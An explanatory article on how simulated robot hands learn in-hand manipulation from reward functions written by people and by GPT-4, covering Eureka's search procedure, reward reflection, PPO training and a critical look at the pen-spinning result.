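# Dexterous manipulation skills learned from reward code written by language models

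## Reward functions, robot hands and three kinds of competence

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and training adjusts the program to make high scores more frequent. In robotics, people have usually written that formula themselves. Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models write it, and simulated robot hands trained with these formulas have learned to turn objects in their fingers. In the best-known case, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote the formula and a simulated hand learned to spin a pen.

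The reward author is the person or language model that writes the reward formula. Reward code is that formula written as a program, and the learner is the neural network that trains on it. The reward author never shows the learner the motion, and may be unable to.

### Learning from a number

At each time step the environment is in some state: for a hand, the angles and velocities of its joints and the position, orientation and speed of the object. The learner picks an action, typically a target angle for each joint. Its policy is the rule that maps a state to a probability for each possible action. The simulator then works out the next state, and the reward function returns a number, $r_t$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

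$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022), an NVIDIA project that taught a robot hand to turn a cube, used 0.998 at 30 steps a second, so a reward 17 seconds away still counted for about 37% of its full value. The reward is the learner's only guidance, so if it goes up when the fingers do something silly, the learner will get better at doing that.

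### Why hands are hard

Most research robots grip with two parallel jaws. The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers and 24 joints, which 20 motors pull through tendons. The outer two joints of each finger (though not the thumb) move as a pair, so a controller has to choose 20 numbers at every step. In the OpenAI paper *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) write that the hand had been on sale since 2005 but was not widely adopted because it was hard to control. The Allegro Hand has four fingers and 16 motor-driven joints, and costs roughly a tenth as much. In simulation, the Shadow Hand also has 20 action dimensions and the Allegro has 16.

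Besides coordinating many joints, a hand turning an object further than a finger can reach must let go with some fingers and grip again while the others hold on. Every touch or release changes the forces on the object. Older methods planned this sequence from exact models of the hand and object and then played it back, which fails when the model is slightly wrong. Small details of the hand can also affect the result. Handa and colleagues found that tape on the palm added enough friction to stop their cube from sliding. On OpenAI's hand, an edge of the object sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulation lacked. If the object falls, the attempt ends, because a hand on a fixed mount can't pick it up.

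The standard test is in-hand reorientation, which means turning an object to a target orientation with the fingers of the hand that holds it. The error is the angle of the single rotation that would bring the object from its current orientation to the target. In the simulated task that Ma and colleagues used, an error below 0.1 radian (about 5.7 degrees) counts as a success, and a new target then appears. The score is the number of successes in a row. The physical-hand projects accepted errors up to 0.4 radian (about 23 degrees). Handa and colleagues trained with the 0.1 radian threshold but tested with 0.4.

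### Sparse and shaped rewards

The simplest reward would use the same criterion as the test, giving 1 when the error is below 0.1 radian and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, and an untrained hand would almost never earn it. If orientations were uniformly random, the chance of landing within an angle $\theta$ of a target would be $(\theta - \sin\theta)/\pi$, which is about 1 in 19,000 for 0.1 radian and about 1 in 300 for 0.4 radian. A hand moving at random will usually drop the cube long before it has a success to learn from.

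A shaped reward gives graded credit for partial progress. Andrychowicz and colleagues paid the learner, at each step, the reduction in the error angle since the step before, plus 5 for reaching a target and minus 20 for a drop. The progress payments have a neat property. Leaving discounting aside, they add up to the starting error minus the final error, so rocking the block back and forth earns nothing. Handa and colleagues wrote a longer formula, with $d$ for the error angle:

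| Term | Formula | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1/(d + 0.1) | 1.0 | Draw the cube towards the target orientation |
| Position | Distance of the cube from a fixed point | −10 | Keep the cube in the hand |
| Action size | Squared action | −0.001 | Discourage very large actions |
| Action change | Squared change in joint targets | −0.25 | Discourage jerky commands |
| Joint speed | Squared joint velocity | −0.003 | Slow the fingers |
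| Goal bonus | Paid when d < 0.1 | 250 | Make reaching the target worthwhile |

The last row is a success bonus, which the environment adds whenever its own check finds that the cube has reached the goal. The bonus of 250 is smaller than it seems, because holding the cube just outside the tolerance, at 0.11 radian, earns about 4.8 per step from the first row and matches the bonus in less than two seconds. Whether reaching the goal earns more than holding the cube near it therefore depends on how fast the hand can reach the next target. The trained policies reached dozens of targets, so the weights that someone had to find for this reward were good enough.

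Researchers usually design reward functions by manual trial and error. In a 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues, cited by Ma and colleagues, 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards this way, and 89% said the rewards they ended up with were sub-optimal.

### PPO and thousands of simulated hands

These projects all train with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The current policy acts for a while in many copies of the simulator and produces a batch of experience. A second network, the value network, predicts the return from each state. Comparing the prediction with what followed gives each action an advantage $\hat A$, positive if the action turned out better than the policy's average. PPO then changes the policy to increase

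$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and $\epsilon$ is usually about 0.2. Making a good action more likely raises this quantity only until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which there is nothing further to gain, so one lucky batch can't drag the policy far. Only training needs the value network, which can therefore use privileged information: exact state, such as the object's velocity, that a simulator has and a physical robot's sensors don't. In *DeXtreme* the value network took in 265 numbers and the policy 50. Nothing in the procedure depends on who wrote the reward.

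PPO is still used for this kind of task. *One Hand to Rule Them All* (2026), a paper on controlling differently built hands through one shared representation, reports training the Shadow Hand with PPO to rotate objects in-hand for about 500 million environment steps in total. At 30 steps a second, one physical hand would need more than six months of continuous operation to complete that many, and physical hands also need breaks. Handa and colleagues rested their robot hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials, and its ribbon cables still burned.

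So the practice happens in simulation, with many copies running at once. In 2018 OpenAI used 384 machines with 16 processor cores each to generate about two years of simulated experience per hour. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) built *Isaac Gym*, which runs the physics on the same graphics processor that trains the network. They claim this is 100 to 1,000 times faster than the usual approach of splitting the work between processors. Handa and colleagues used that simulator to run 16,384 simulated hands on each of eight graphics processors, generating about 42 years of experience in 32 hours. NVIDIA has since released a similar framework, *Isaac Lab* (2025).

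Reducing the time and hardware needed for training is especially useful for reward design, because the only real way to test a reward is to train a learner on it and look at the result. When each test took several days on a cluster, a designer could try only a handful of rewards. A program can try dozens once training fits on one or two graphics processors.

### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues state the reward author's task formally, adapting a definition from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2010). It has four ingredients:

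- a world model $M$, meaning the states, the actions, and the rule by which one state follows another;
- a set of reward functions to choose from;
- a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns the policy that results from training on it in $M$;
- a success score $F$ (the papers call it the fitness function), which assigns a number to any finished policy.

The goal is to find the $R$ that maximizes $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$. In the version for language models, $R$ must be code and the task is described in a line of text.

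$F$ scores the trained policy, not the reward, so a policy trained on a sensible-looking reward can score zero and lose to one trained on an odd-looking reward. Whoever writes the reward can submit a trained policy to $F$ for a score but can't see how $F$ computes it. The score holds only for that world model and learning algorithm, since the same reward can train well under one algorithm's settings and badly under another's. The reward writer may also use $F$ itself as the reward, which on the reorientation task amounts to using the sparse reward.

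The definition also takes $F$ as given, and in most of this research a person supplies it. The reorientation benchmark came with a preprogrammed count of consecutive successes. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which took language-model rewards to a physical Allegro Hand with touch sensors, likewise scored candidates by a running count of small rotations that the environment checks. If $F$ measures the wrong thing, the best $R$ is the one that produces the most of it. Ma and colleagues concede that a fixed score may not match what people intend, and that open-ended tasks may have no score.

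### Performing, specifying, measuring

That formula involves two abilities, writing $R$ and supplying $F$, but not the ability to carry out the motion. Pen spinning is a good example for distinguishing the three, because most people can think of someone who has one without the others.

A student who has practised for years can spin a pen round their thumb without looking, but probably can't say how far each joint bends at each moment, let alone write a formula that would teach the movement. A programmer who drops the pen every time can still write a plausible formula that gives points for rotation speed about the right axis, subtracts some for distance from the palm, and subtracts many more for a drop. Writing it takes some idea of which quantities matter and what partial progress looks like, but no finger skill. A friend who can neither spin a pen nor program can still count the turns and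 see when the pen falls.

The line between specifying and measuring is less clear. In the pen task of Ma and colleagues, the environment holds a fixed list of target orientations, and one pass through the list counts as one cycle of spinning. Whoever wrote the list had to know which orientations a spinning pen passes through, but not what the fingers do in between. The list is a measure because it defines when a cycle is complete. It also specifies a good part of the trick, because it gives the learner the pen's next target at each stage. Credit for a result like this therefore has to be split between the list and the language model's code.

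Measuring success is also harder on a physical hand. A simulator already has the cube's exact orientation, so a success check takes one line of code, but on a physical hand someone must build a system to track the object. The camera-based tracker of Andrychowicz and colleagues was off by about 5 degrees and 9 millimetres on real images, and the orientation error alone was nearly as large as the 0.1-radian tolerance. The score also depends on the definition of success. A cube that swings through the target without stopping is usually counted as a success. When Handa and colleagues required the cube to stay within tolerance for 10 consecutive frames, their average in simulation fell from 38.4 successes to 33.3, and at 20 frames it fell to 27.3. However, they had not trained the policy to hold the cube still.

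### Skills from hand-written rewards, 2018 to 2022

People wrote reward functions for robot hands well before language models did. OpenAI's 2018 reward combined progress towards the goal, a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for dropping the object. It had no terms for fingers or grasps, and the learner saw no human demonstrations. The learner still developed grips that people use, such as the tripod grasp, and finger gaiting, in which fingers take turns to hold and move the object. Unlike people, it favoured the little finger for precision grips, probably because the Shadow Hand's little finger has an extra joint. On the physical hand, with motion capture tracking the block, it achieved a median of 13 consecutive reorientations over ten trials. The median in simulation was 50, the maximum allowed. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe such problems as out of reach for existing methods that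 did not use learning.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) kept the same reward and changed the object. An ordinary software solver supplied the sequence of moves, and the learner only had to execute each one, either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube. Training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten trials, the best policy got through half of a fair scramble 60% of the time and a full one 20% of the time, so the headline result rests on two complete runs. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors for its face angles. With cameras alone, the success rates were 20% and zero.

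In 2022, DeXtreme repeated the block reorientation task on the cheaper Allegro Hand with three ordinary cameras. Its best model averaged between 20.8 and 27.8 successes depending on the day, and one run reached 112. OpenAI's camera-based result was 15.2, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the hands differ so much and OpenAI stopped counting at 50.

These learners surpassed the engineers who wrote their rewards at controlling this particular robot hand. Any of the engineers could turn a block in their own fingers far more reliably than the robot did, but they could not write out the joint commands the robot hand needed a dozen times a second as the block slipped. Learners were therefore exceeding their reward authors in this sense at least five years before the language-model results. The human authors did, however, know from their own hands what turning a block is like. They also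 chose the success test and could see for themselves when the cube fell. Language models then took over writing the reward $R$, while people mostly still chose the success test $F$.

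## How a language model writes, tests and revises reward code

Eureka places GPT-4 inside a search program. GPT-4 writes reward code, and the program trains learners on it, scores them and sends GPT-4 a summary for its next attempt. One search goes like this:

1. The program sends GPT-4 a sentence describing the task, together with the simulator code that defines the state variables.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each without sight of the others.
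3. The program trains a separate policy on every function that runs.
4. It computes the success score $F$ of each policy and keeps the reward code behind the highest one.
5. It sends GPT-4 that code with a text summary of how training went, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions.

The search ends after five rounds. GPT-4's own weights stay fixed throughout, and nobody edits the candidates along the way.

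### The prompt

Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same general instructions for all 29 of their tasks. They addressed it as "a reward engineer", showed it an empty Python function, and asked for code that returns the total reward and a list of its separate components. The search program needs the list to track each component during training.

The prompt describes each task in a short sentence, which for the Shadow Hand is "To make the shadow hand spin the object to a target orientation". It also includes the simulator function that computes the learner's observations, with variables for quantities such as the object's orientation, the target orientation and the fingertip positions. A script extracts this function from the simulator's source code and leaves out any existing human-written reward. Ma and colleagues trimmed the code partly to save money and fit it into GPT-4's context window.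 They also wanted to keep the simulator's internals out of the prompt, so that the same prompt could be expected to work with other simulators.

GPT-4 may use only the variables in that code, so people have already decided which quantities are available. In one printed example for the Shadow Hand, GPT-4's first attempt used just two of them, the object's orientation and the target orientation. At each step it gave a reward of $e^{-20\delta}$, where $\delta$ measures the mismatch between the two. The reward is 1 when they match exactly and falls towards 0 as the object turns away from the target.

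That shape comes partly from the prompt. Ma and colleagues suggest exponentials to keep the reward within a fixed range, and they require a separate named constant, called a temperature, inside each one. The temperature here is 20, and a larger value would make the reward drop faster. GPT-4 doesn't have to use exponentials, but its programs for the Shadow Hand rely on them.

### Sixteen candidates, one training run each

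Some reward programs crash before training starts, for example because GPT-4 gave a variable the wrong type. Sampling 16 programs at a time is an easy way to guard against this. Even if four programs in five crashed, all 16 would crash only about 3% of the time. Ma and colleagues report that the first batch contained at least one working program in every environment they tried.

Writing reward code that runs gets harder as the simulator's code grows. Field and colleagues used Eureka's prompt in an environment with more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples, and the language models often wrote code with syntax errors or mismatched types. Listing every variable's name and type in the function's outline greatly reduced these errors.

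Each program that executes then gets one PPO training run with the task's original settings. People had tuned those settings for the human-written reward, which probably puts GPT-4's code at a slight disadvantage.

Training on each candidate reward only once is a bigger weakness. Two runs on the same reward can end with quite different scores, because the learner's starting weights and early experience are both random. The highest of 16 single-run scores is therefore likely to include some luck, and the search may carry forward a mediocre reward that scored well by chance. Ma and colleagues protect the published score from this by training on the final reward five more times and averaging the results, but that doesn't correct for the effect of luck on which candidates survived earlier in the search.

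Each round starts from the best candidate of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The program separately stores the best candidate found so far and returns it at the end, so a poor round uses some computing time but can't lower the final answer's score, as measured during the search.

### Reward reflection

The success score on its own gives GPT-4 little to work with. If a policy turns the cube to 9 targets, the 9 doesn't reveal which line of the reward helped and which did nothing. So the program also records every reward component at regular points during training and writes the values out as text. This is the reward reflection. For the first Shadow Hand attempt described above, it included these numbers:

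| Quantity | Start of training | Second snapshot | Last snapshot | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rotation component | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Successes in a row | 0.00 | 0.83 | 8.83 | 9.29 |
| Episode length (steps) | 7 | 384 | 434 | 482 |

The hand learned early not to drop the cube. After that, the rotation component hardly changed, while the number of successes grew about tenfold.

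Ma and colleagues attach advice on interpreting such numbers to every reflection. If the success rate stays near zero, they tell GPT-4 that "you must rewrite the entire reward function". If a component's values barely change, they tell it that "RL is not able to optimize this component as it is written" and that it should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping the component. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 must bring it back into proportion.

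An experienced engineer might give a new colleague the same rules. They link each symptom to a likely fault and a repair, though they aren't specific to hands or cubes and include no particular formula. GPT-4 still has to decide which rule applies and what new code to write, but some of the credit for a sensible revision belongs to whoever wrote the rules.

The second rule can also mislead, because by that rule the flat rotation component in the table looks like a failure even if the hand is improving. Each success brings a new target, usually far from the cube's current orientation, so the average alignment can stay the same while the hand gets much better at reaching targets. GPT-4 described the component as mostly adequate and kept it despite the rule, then added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

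The revised reward scored 10.43, up from 9.29. This 12% gain is weak evidence that the penalty helped, because it compares only one training run of each reward. The evidence is weaker still because the formula penalises speeds just above its threshold and almost ignores much higher ones, which is the opposite of the purpose described in GPT-4's output.

The advice worked more as intended in another example, in which a simulated humanoid learns to run. One component rewarded forward speed and had climbed to 204 by the last snapshot. Another rewarded keeping the torso high and stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 identified the imbalance and changed both temperatures. At the same speed and height, the two components would now be about 2.9 and 1.1. GPT-4 also added a penalty for large actions, and the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. These are again single runs, but here the edit does follow from the numbers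 in the reflection.

To save space, Ma and colleagues keep only the general instructions, the last round's best reward and its reflection in the conversation with GPT-4. The conversation omits that round's 15 losing candidates and everything from earlier rounds, so GPT-4 may propose an idea that has already failed. A human engineer who kept notes would have an advantage here. Ma and colleagues say the simplification worked well in practice, and they repeat the search from scratch to reduce the risk of getting stuck.

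### The search budget

Each search produces 16 candidates in each of five rounds, for a total of 80. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, or up to 400 candidates, and generally reported the best result of the five. Across 29 tasks, that is up to 11,600 training runs before the final evaluations.

Fast simulation makes this search practical. Makoviychuk and colleagues report that a Shadow Hand took 35 minutes to learn to rotate a cube on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 80 candidates would take about 47 hours on one processor, or 6 hours on a machine with eight. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' report that each search took less than a day on their eight-processor machine. They add that four older V100 processors would be enough, which many university laboratories could provide.

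A program does the trial and error that most reward designers describe doing by hand. GPT-4 only has to write candidates good enough that one in a few hundred trains well, and to improve on the previous best more often than chance would. This is much easier than getting the reward right the first time, but it requires a reliable way to identify the best candidate.

### Earlier systems

Two systems from earlier in 2023 also used language models to produce rewards. One was *Language to Rewards*, by Yu and colleagues. According to Ma and colleagues, who rebuilt it for comparison, one language model fills in a template describing the motion, for instance by choosing whether one object should be close to or far from another. A second model turns the completed template into calls to reward terms that people wrote beforehand, and the total reward is the sum of those terms.

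The template makes errors less likely, but it also limits the rewards the model can write. In the rebuilt version, the reward for pouring from a kettle consisted of six terms, each for bringing a pair of points closer together, such as the kettle's spout and the bucket's handle. The model could not make one term depend on another, or reward pouring only once both hands had a grip. The human-written reward for the same task includes such a condition: it rewards bringing the spout towards the bucket only when the fingers of both hands are near their handles.

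People also had to write a new template and new reward terms for each kind of environment. Ma and colleagues built those terms from pieces of the human-written rewards where they could, which gave *Language to Rewards* some help that Eureka did not have. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it's hard to say what a fair comparison would be, because the result depends on how much effort someone puts into the template.

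*Text2Reward*, by Xie and colleagues, is much closer to Eureka. Its language model writes ordinary reward code using variables that describe the robot and the objects, with no fixed set of terms. To guide revisions, a person watches the trained robot and tells the model in words what went wrong. Eureka uses the success score and the reward reflection instead, so it can go through hundreds of candidates without anyone watching, if the task already has a success score.

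### Who supplies what

The table divides up the work for the Shadow Hand reorientation task.

| Ingredient | Supplied by | In this task |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | People | The physics, the hand and the cube |
| State variables | People | Orientations, positions and velocities that the reward may use |
| Task sentence | People | One line of English |
| Episode rules | People | A new target after each success; the attempt ends after a drop or when time runs out |
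| Success score | People | Successes in a row, each within 0.1 radian |
| Learning algorithm | People | PPO, with settings tuned for the human-written reward |
| Search procedure and advice | People | 16 candidates, five rounds, rules for reading the reflection |
| Shaped reward | GPT-4 | Which variables to use, in what formulas and with what weights |
| Revisions | GPT-4 | What to change, add or drop after each round |

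People supplied most of the items in the table, but GPT-4 contributed more than the number of rows suggests. It wrote the shaped reward, which engineers find hard to get right, while most of the other items already existed. Ma and colleagues took the simulator, the sentence describing the task, the score and the PPO settings from public benchmarks, where other researchers had used them with rewards written by people. Someone starting on a new task would have to build all of these before using Eureka.

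Some task descriptions give more help than this one. Twenty of the 29 tasks come from a benchmark for pairs of Shadow Hands, where a description can be a paragraph long. For a task in which one hand must pass an object to the other, the description explains that the first hand can't touch the target or roll the object across, so it has to throw it. Anyone writing a reward from that description already knows the strategy and only has to find a formula that encourages it.

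In other tasks the description is misleading. DoorCloseInward is described as a task in which the hands open a closed door, but its success check passes when the distance between the door handles falls below 0.5. The check for the companion task, DoorOpenInward, passes when that distance is above 0.5, so the two descriptions appear to have been swapped. Reward code that followed the DoorCloseInward description would then train a policy that scores zero, and the search would favour any candidate that happened to close the door, because the success score defines the task in practice.

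### A success bonus inside the training reward

So far the success score has acted only after training, when the program ranks the finished policies. Field and colleagues, who built *Text2Touch* on top of Eureka, describe a second role for the human-written success test. They state that Eureka originally added a fixed success bonus $B$ to the language model's reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{LLM}} + B$$

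If they are right, the success test is used twice, first to train the learner and then to choose among the results. Because the bonus would also reward success, GPT-4's code would only have to guide the hand close enough to the target to start collecting it. Much of the remaining learning could then come from the bonus.

Ma and colleagues' published pseudocode has no such term. In it, GPT-4's reward goes into training, which returns the success score. Field and colleagues give no value for $B$, and its size matters a great deal. If $B$ were 250, the bonus that Handa and colleagues used in their hand-written reward for a similar task, nine successes in the Shadow Hand example would add about 2,250 over an episode. GPT-4's rotation component, averaging 0.32 over 434 steps, would add about 140. Most of the training signal would then come from the human-written check.

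The printed example offers some indirect evidence that a bonus was present. Under GPT-4's formula alone, a hand that held the cube 0.11 radian from the target, just outside the tolerance, would receive about 0.985 per step for as long as it stayed there. Reaching the target would bring a new one, usually with a much lower reward at first. A learner trained only on that formula should therefore learn to stop just short. Instead, the successes kept rising and the rotation component stayed around a third of its maximum, as one would expect if each success earned a bonus.

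This isn't conclusive, because holding a cube at exactly the wrong angle takes fine control, and a hand that aims for perfect alignment will often slip inside the tolerance whether or not that is rewarded. The example also doesn't show how large any bonus was. Field and colleagues' account makes the double role of the success test likely, but its importance on the Shadow Hand task remains uncertain. Eureka's code is public, and the project's GitHub organisation, eureka-research, lists its last update as May 2024, so the environment file for the task should be enough to check both points.

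If there was a bonus, GPT-4 would also have been revising one part of the reward without seeing the other, so it could not have balanced the two deliberately. The printed reflection lists GPT-4's own component, the successes and the episode length, but no bonus. A fixed bonus can't suit every candidate reward either. The humanoid's speed component reached 204 per step, while the Shadow Hand's rotation component cannot exceed 1, so a bonus that dominates the hand's reward could be negligible in the humanoid's. Field and colleagues say they let the language model scale the bonus itself for this reason.

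The bonus alone would be a sparse reward that an untrained hand almost never earns, so even with a large bonus, the hand would need GPT-4's shaped reward to reach its first successes. How much of the skill learned after that comes from GPT-4's formulas rather than the success check depends on the size of $B$.

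## Pen spinning by a simulated hand

Pen spinning is Eureka's best-known result, but it isn't one of the 29 benchmark tasks. Ma and colleagues added it to see whether Eureka could help with a skill they considered truly novel. A simulated Shadow Hand had to turn a pen through a set pattern for as many cycles as possible.

Ma and colleagues replaced the cube in the standard Shadow Hand task with a pen model that already came with Isaac Gym, and left every physics setting unchanged. They say this ensures physical realism. Keeping the settings means that nobody made the pen easier to hold, for example by raising its friction, but it doesn't show that the simulated contacts behave like those of a real pen, and the paper reports no test of that.

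### Random targets, then waypoints

Training had two stages. In both, reaching one target orientation brings up the next. The stages differ in how the environment picks it.

In stage one, the environment draws each target at random, as in the cube task. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to find a reward for this task and used it to train a policy. Stage two starts from that policy and keeps the same reward, but takes its targets from a fixed list of orientations, called waypoints. One pass through the list in order is a cycle, and the hand can repeat the cycle until the episode runs out of time. The two stages form a curriculum, in which an easier task prepares the learner for a harder one.

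The waypoints describe a rotation about a fixed axis. In the main version, Ma and colleagues chose an axis perpendicular to the palm, so the pen turns in a plane parallel to the palm. They compare this to the "finger pass", a trick in which people pass a pen from finger to finger. But the waypoints specify only how the pen turns, so the simulated hand could use its fingers in any way that worked.

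Writing such a list takes very little. One simple method is to start from some orientation $g_0$ and rotate it about the axis $\hat u$ in $N$ equal steps:

$$g_k = \mathrm{Rot}\!\left(\hat u,\ \tfrac{2\pi k}{N}\right) g_0, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1$$

The paper's description doesn't give the number of waypoints or how close the pen must come to each. The number matters because the waypoints also define success. If there were only two, half a turn apart, a hand could swing the pen back and forth and score full cycles without spinning it. With three or more equal steps, the shortest way to the next target is to keep turning the pen in the same direction. Ma and colleagues describe the pen as moving in circles, so they presumably used enough waypoints to favor spinning.

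They also trained policies for several other spins, about axes whose x, y and z components are each −1, 0 or 1. This allows 13 different axes, with two directions of spin about each. Changing these three numbers is enough to produce the list of target orientations for another spin, but the fingers have to be trained to move in a new way for each one.

### Many cycles or none

Ma and colleagues compared three policies, all of which trained on GPT-4's reward:

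| Policy | Practised random targets | Practised waypoints | Cycles completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Yes | No | None |
| Scratch | No | Yes | None |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | Yes | "Many cycles in a row" |

The text gives no number for "many" and leaves the details to a plot of training curves. It also doesn't specify how many training runs the pen result is based on, or whether it is a five-run average like the benchmark results. A gap between many and none is unlikely to be noise, but without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether fine-tuning works nearly every time or only sometimes.

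The pre-trained policy completed no cycles, even though it had been trained to reach arbitrary orientations and the waypoints are just orientations. To complete a cycle, it had to reach every waypoint in a row without a failure. If it reached each waypoint 80% of the time before dropping the pen or running out of time, it would get through a list of 12 only about 7% of the time. Its training also prepared it poorly for continuous turning. A random target lies on average about 126 degrees from the pen's current orientation, in no consistent direction, so training did not teach it to keep the pen moving the same way.

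The scratch policy's failure is harder to explain, and Ma and colleagues don't try to. One possible reason is that random targets vary widely in difficulty, while a fixed list gives every simulated hand the same few targets. About 1 in 130 random targets lies within 30 degrees of the pen's current orientation, so among thousands of hands, dozens start with an easy target and can learn from it. If the first target on a fixed list is too hard for an untrained policy to reach, no hand gets to practise the second.

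### What the learner found and what it was given

The learner had no demonstrations, so it had to discover which fingers should push, when to let go, how to catch the pen on the far side, and how to time these movements while the pen kept turning. The waypoints specify only the pen's orientation, not its position in the hand or how the fingers should move.

People supplied the list of waypoints, the automatic switch from one waypoint to the next, and the order of the two stages. The policy still needs the list after training, because it takes the current target as an input. It has learned to move a pen quickly from one orientation to the next, while the environment tracks the pattern and provides each target.

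GPT-4 contributed the reward that both stages used. Ma and colleagues instructed Eureka to produce a reward for turning a pen to random targets, then reused it for spinning. So GPT-4 did not break the trick into stages and, by this account, did not write a reward specifically for spinning.

The project page shows the pen-spinning videos without their reward code. It does publish the best reward for ShadowHandPen, but that task is pulling the cap off a pen with two hands. The nearest printed example is GPT-4's reward for the cube task on the same Shadow Hand. Its largest term, with a weight of 0.5, rewards matching the target orientation. A term with a weight of 0.3 is meant to keep the fingertips near the object, and a penalty with a weight of 0.2 is meant to discourage fast rotation. If the pen reward was similar, it mentioned the fingers only to keep them near the pen and did not specify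 which finger should move or when.

A reward of this kind also gives the learner an incentive not to spin the pen, just as GPT-4's first cube formula favoured stopping just short of the target. If the waypoints were 30 degrees apart, that formula would give about 0.985 per step for holding the pen still just outside the cube task's tolerance, but only about 0.83 for turning it steadily from waypoint to waypoint.

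Something else must therefore have rewarded spinning, unless the pen reward differed a lot from that formula. The obvious candidate is again the success bonus that Field and colleagues describe, since a hand that receives a bonus at every waypoint should move through the list as fast as it can. Accidental slips into the tolerance explain the pen's behavior less convincingly than the cube's, because the pen went through many rapid cycles in a row. If the bonus did drive the spinning, a large part of the training signal in stage two came from a check that people wrote.

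### Missing controls

The three-way comparison shows that this reward works with both stages of the curriculum and fails with either one alone. It can't show how much GPT-4's reward mattered, because Ma and colleagues didn't test any other reward with the same two stages.

Ma and colleagues report no attempt to spin a pen with a manual reward, although they list pen spinning as a task that was "previously not feasible by manual reward engineering". The most useful missing control is to train with the human-written reward that came with the Shadow Hand environment. That reward should need little or no change, because it depends on the object's position and orientation and not on its shape. Even if the pen took several times as long as the cube's 35 minutes, both stages of training could be finished in an afternoon. If the human-written reward also produced many cycles, the success at pen spinning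 would be due mostly to the curriculum, but if it produced none, the case for GPT-4's reward would be much stronger.

A second control would keep GPT-4's reward for stage one and use only the success check as the reward in stage two. After stage one, the hand may already reach nearby orientations often enough to learn from this sparse reward alone. If so, GPT-4's formulas would have mattered for learning to handle the pen but not to spin it.

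The result of training from scratch doesn't show whether GPT-4 could write a reward that works without a curriculum, because the reward came from a search on a different task. Running Eureka's search directly on the waypoint task, with completed cycles as the success score, would also help answer that question.

### An earlier simulated hand that spun a pen

There is some evidence about what a human-written reward can do, and it predates Eureka by three years. Charlesworth and Montana (2020), in *Solving Challenging Dexterous Manipulation Tasks With Trajectory Optimisation and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated Shadow Hand to spin a long pen. They called the task PenSpin and wrote a reward with two terms:

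$$r = \omega_3 - 15\,|b_z - t_z|$$

Here $\omega_3$ is one component of the pen's angular velocity, and $b_z$ and $t_z$ are the heights of its two ends. The first term rewards spinning and the second penalises tilting. If one end is 10 centimetres higher than the other, the penalty equals the reward for spinning at about a quarter of a turn per second. Neither this formula nor the waypoints specify anything about the fingers.

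Reinforcement learning on this reward failed at first. TD3, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, never got the pen to spin properly. Charlesworth and Montana suggest that the hand needs a fairly precise series of actions to get the pen into position, and that random exploration is very unlikely to find it consistently. They got round this in two steps:

1. A planning program tried out many short action sequences in the simulator, kept the best and varied them slightly. It then took the first action of the best sequence and planned again. It almost always got the pen spinning for a while, but in every trial it dropped the pen or got it stuck before the 250 steps were up.
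2. They then trained a TD3 policy that often began its practice from a state recorded during one of these partial spins. As training went on, it started from such states less and less.

Eight of ten training runs learned to spin the pen, and the other two never improved on plain TD3. Each command to the hand was a blend of 70% new action and 30% previous action. Without this blending, only one run in ten did much better than plain TD3. The final policy kept going beyond the usual 250 steps and appeared able to spin the pen indefinitely, though that judgement comes from watching video.

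| | Charlesworth and Montana | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | Simulated Shadow Hand | Simulated Shadow Hand |
| Simulator | MuJoCo | Isaac Gym |
| Reward author | People | GPT-4, possibly with a success bonus that people wrote |
| What defines the spin | Rotation speed, with a penalty for tilting | A list of target orientations |
| Policy needs a target while spinning | No | Yes |
| Preparation | Partial spins from a planner | Practice on random targets |
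| Result without preparation | No proper spin | No full cycle |
| Result with preparation | 8 of 10 runs learned to spin | Many cycles in a row |

In both experiments, the reward was good enough to train a spinning policy only once the learner had some way to get started. This makes it more likely that the curriculum accounted for much of Eureka's success. The comparison doesn't replace the missing control, because the experiments differed in algorithm, simulator and definition of a spin as well as in who wrote the reward.

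Ma and colleagues claim to show "for the first time" a simulated Shadow Hand that can perform pen-spinning tricks, and their project page repeats the claim without the word "simulated". The claim is wrong as worded, because Charlesworth and Montana, whom they don't cite, had already shown a simulated hand spinning a pen. Ma and colleagues could argue that theirs was the first rapid spinning, but Charlesworth and Montana also describe their hand as spinning the pen quickly, and neither paper's text gives a speed in turns per second. Two narrower claims look safer. Eureka's may well be the first pen spinning learned from a reward that a language model wrote, and its hand spun the pen about several chosen axes, while PenSpin had only one.

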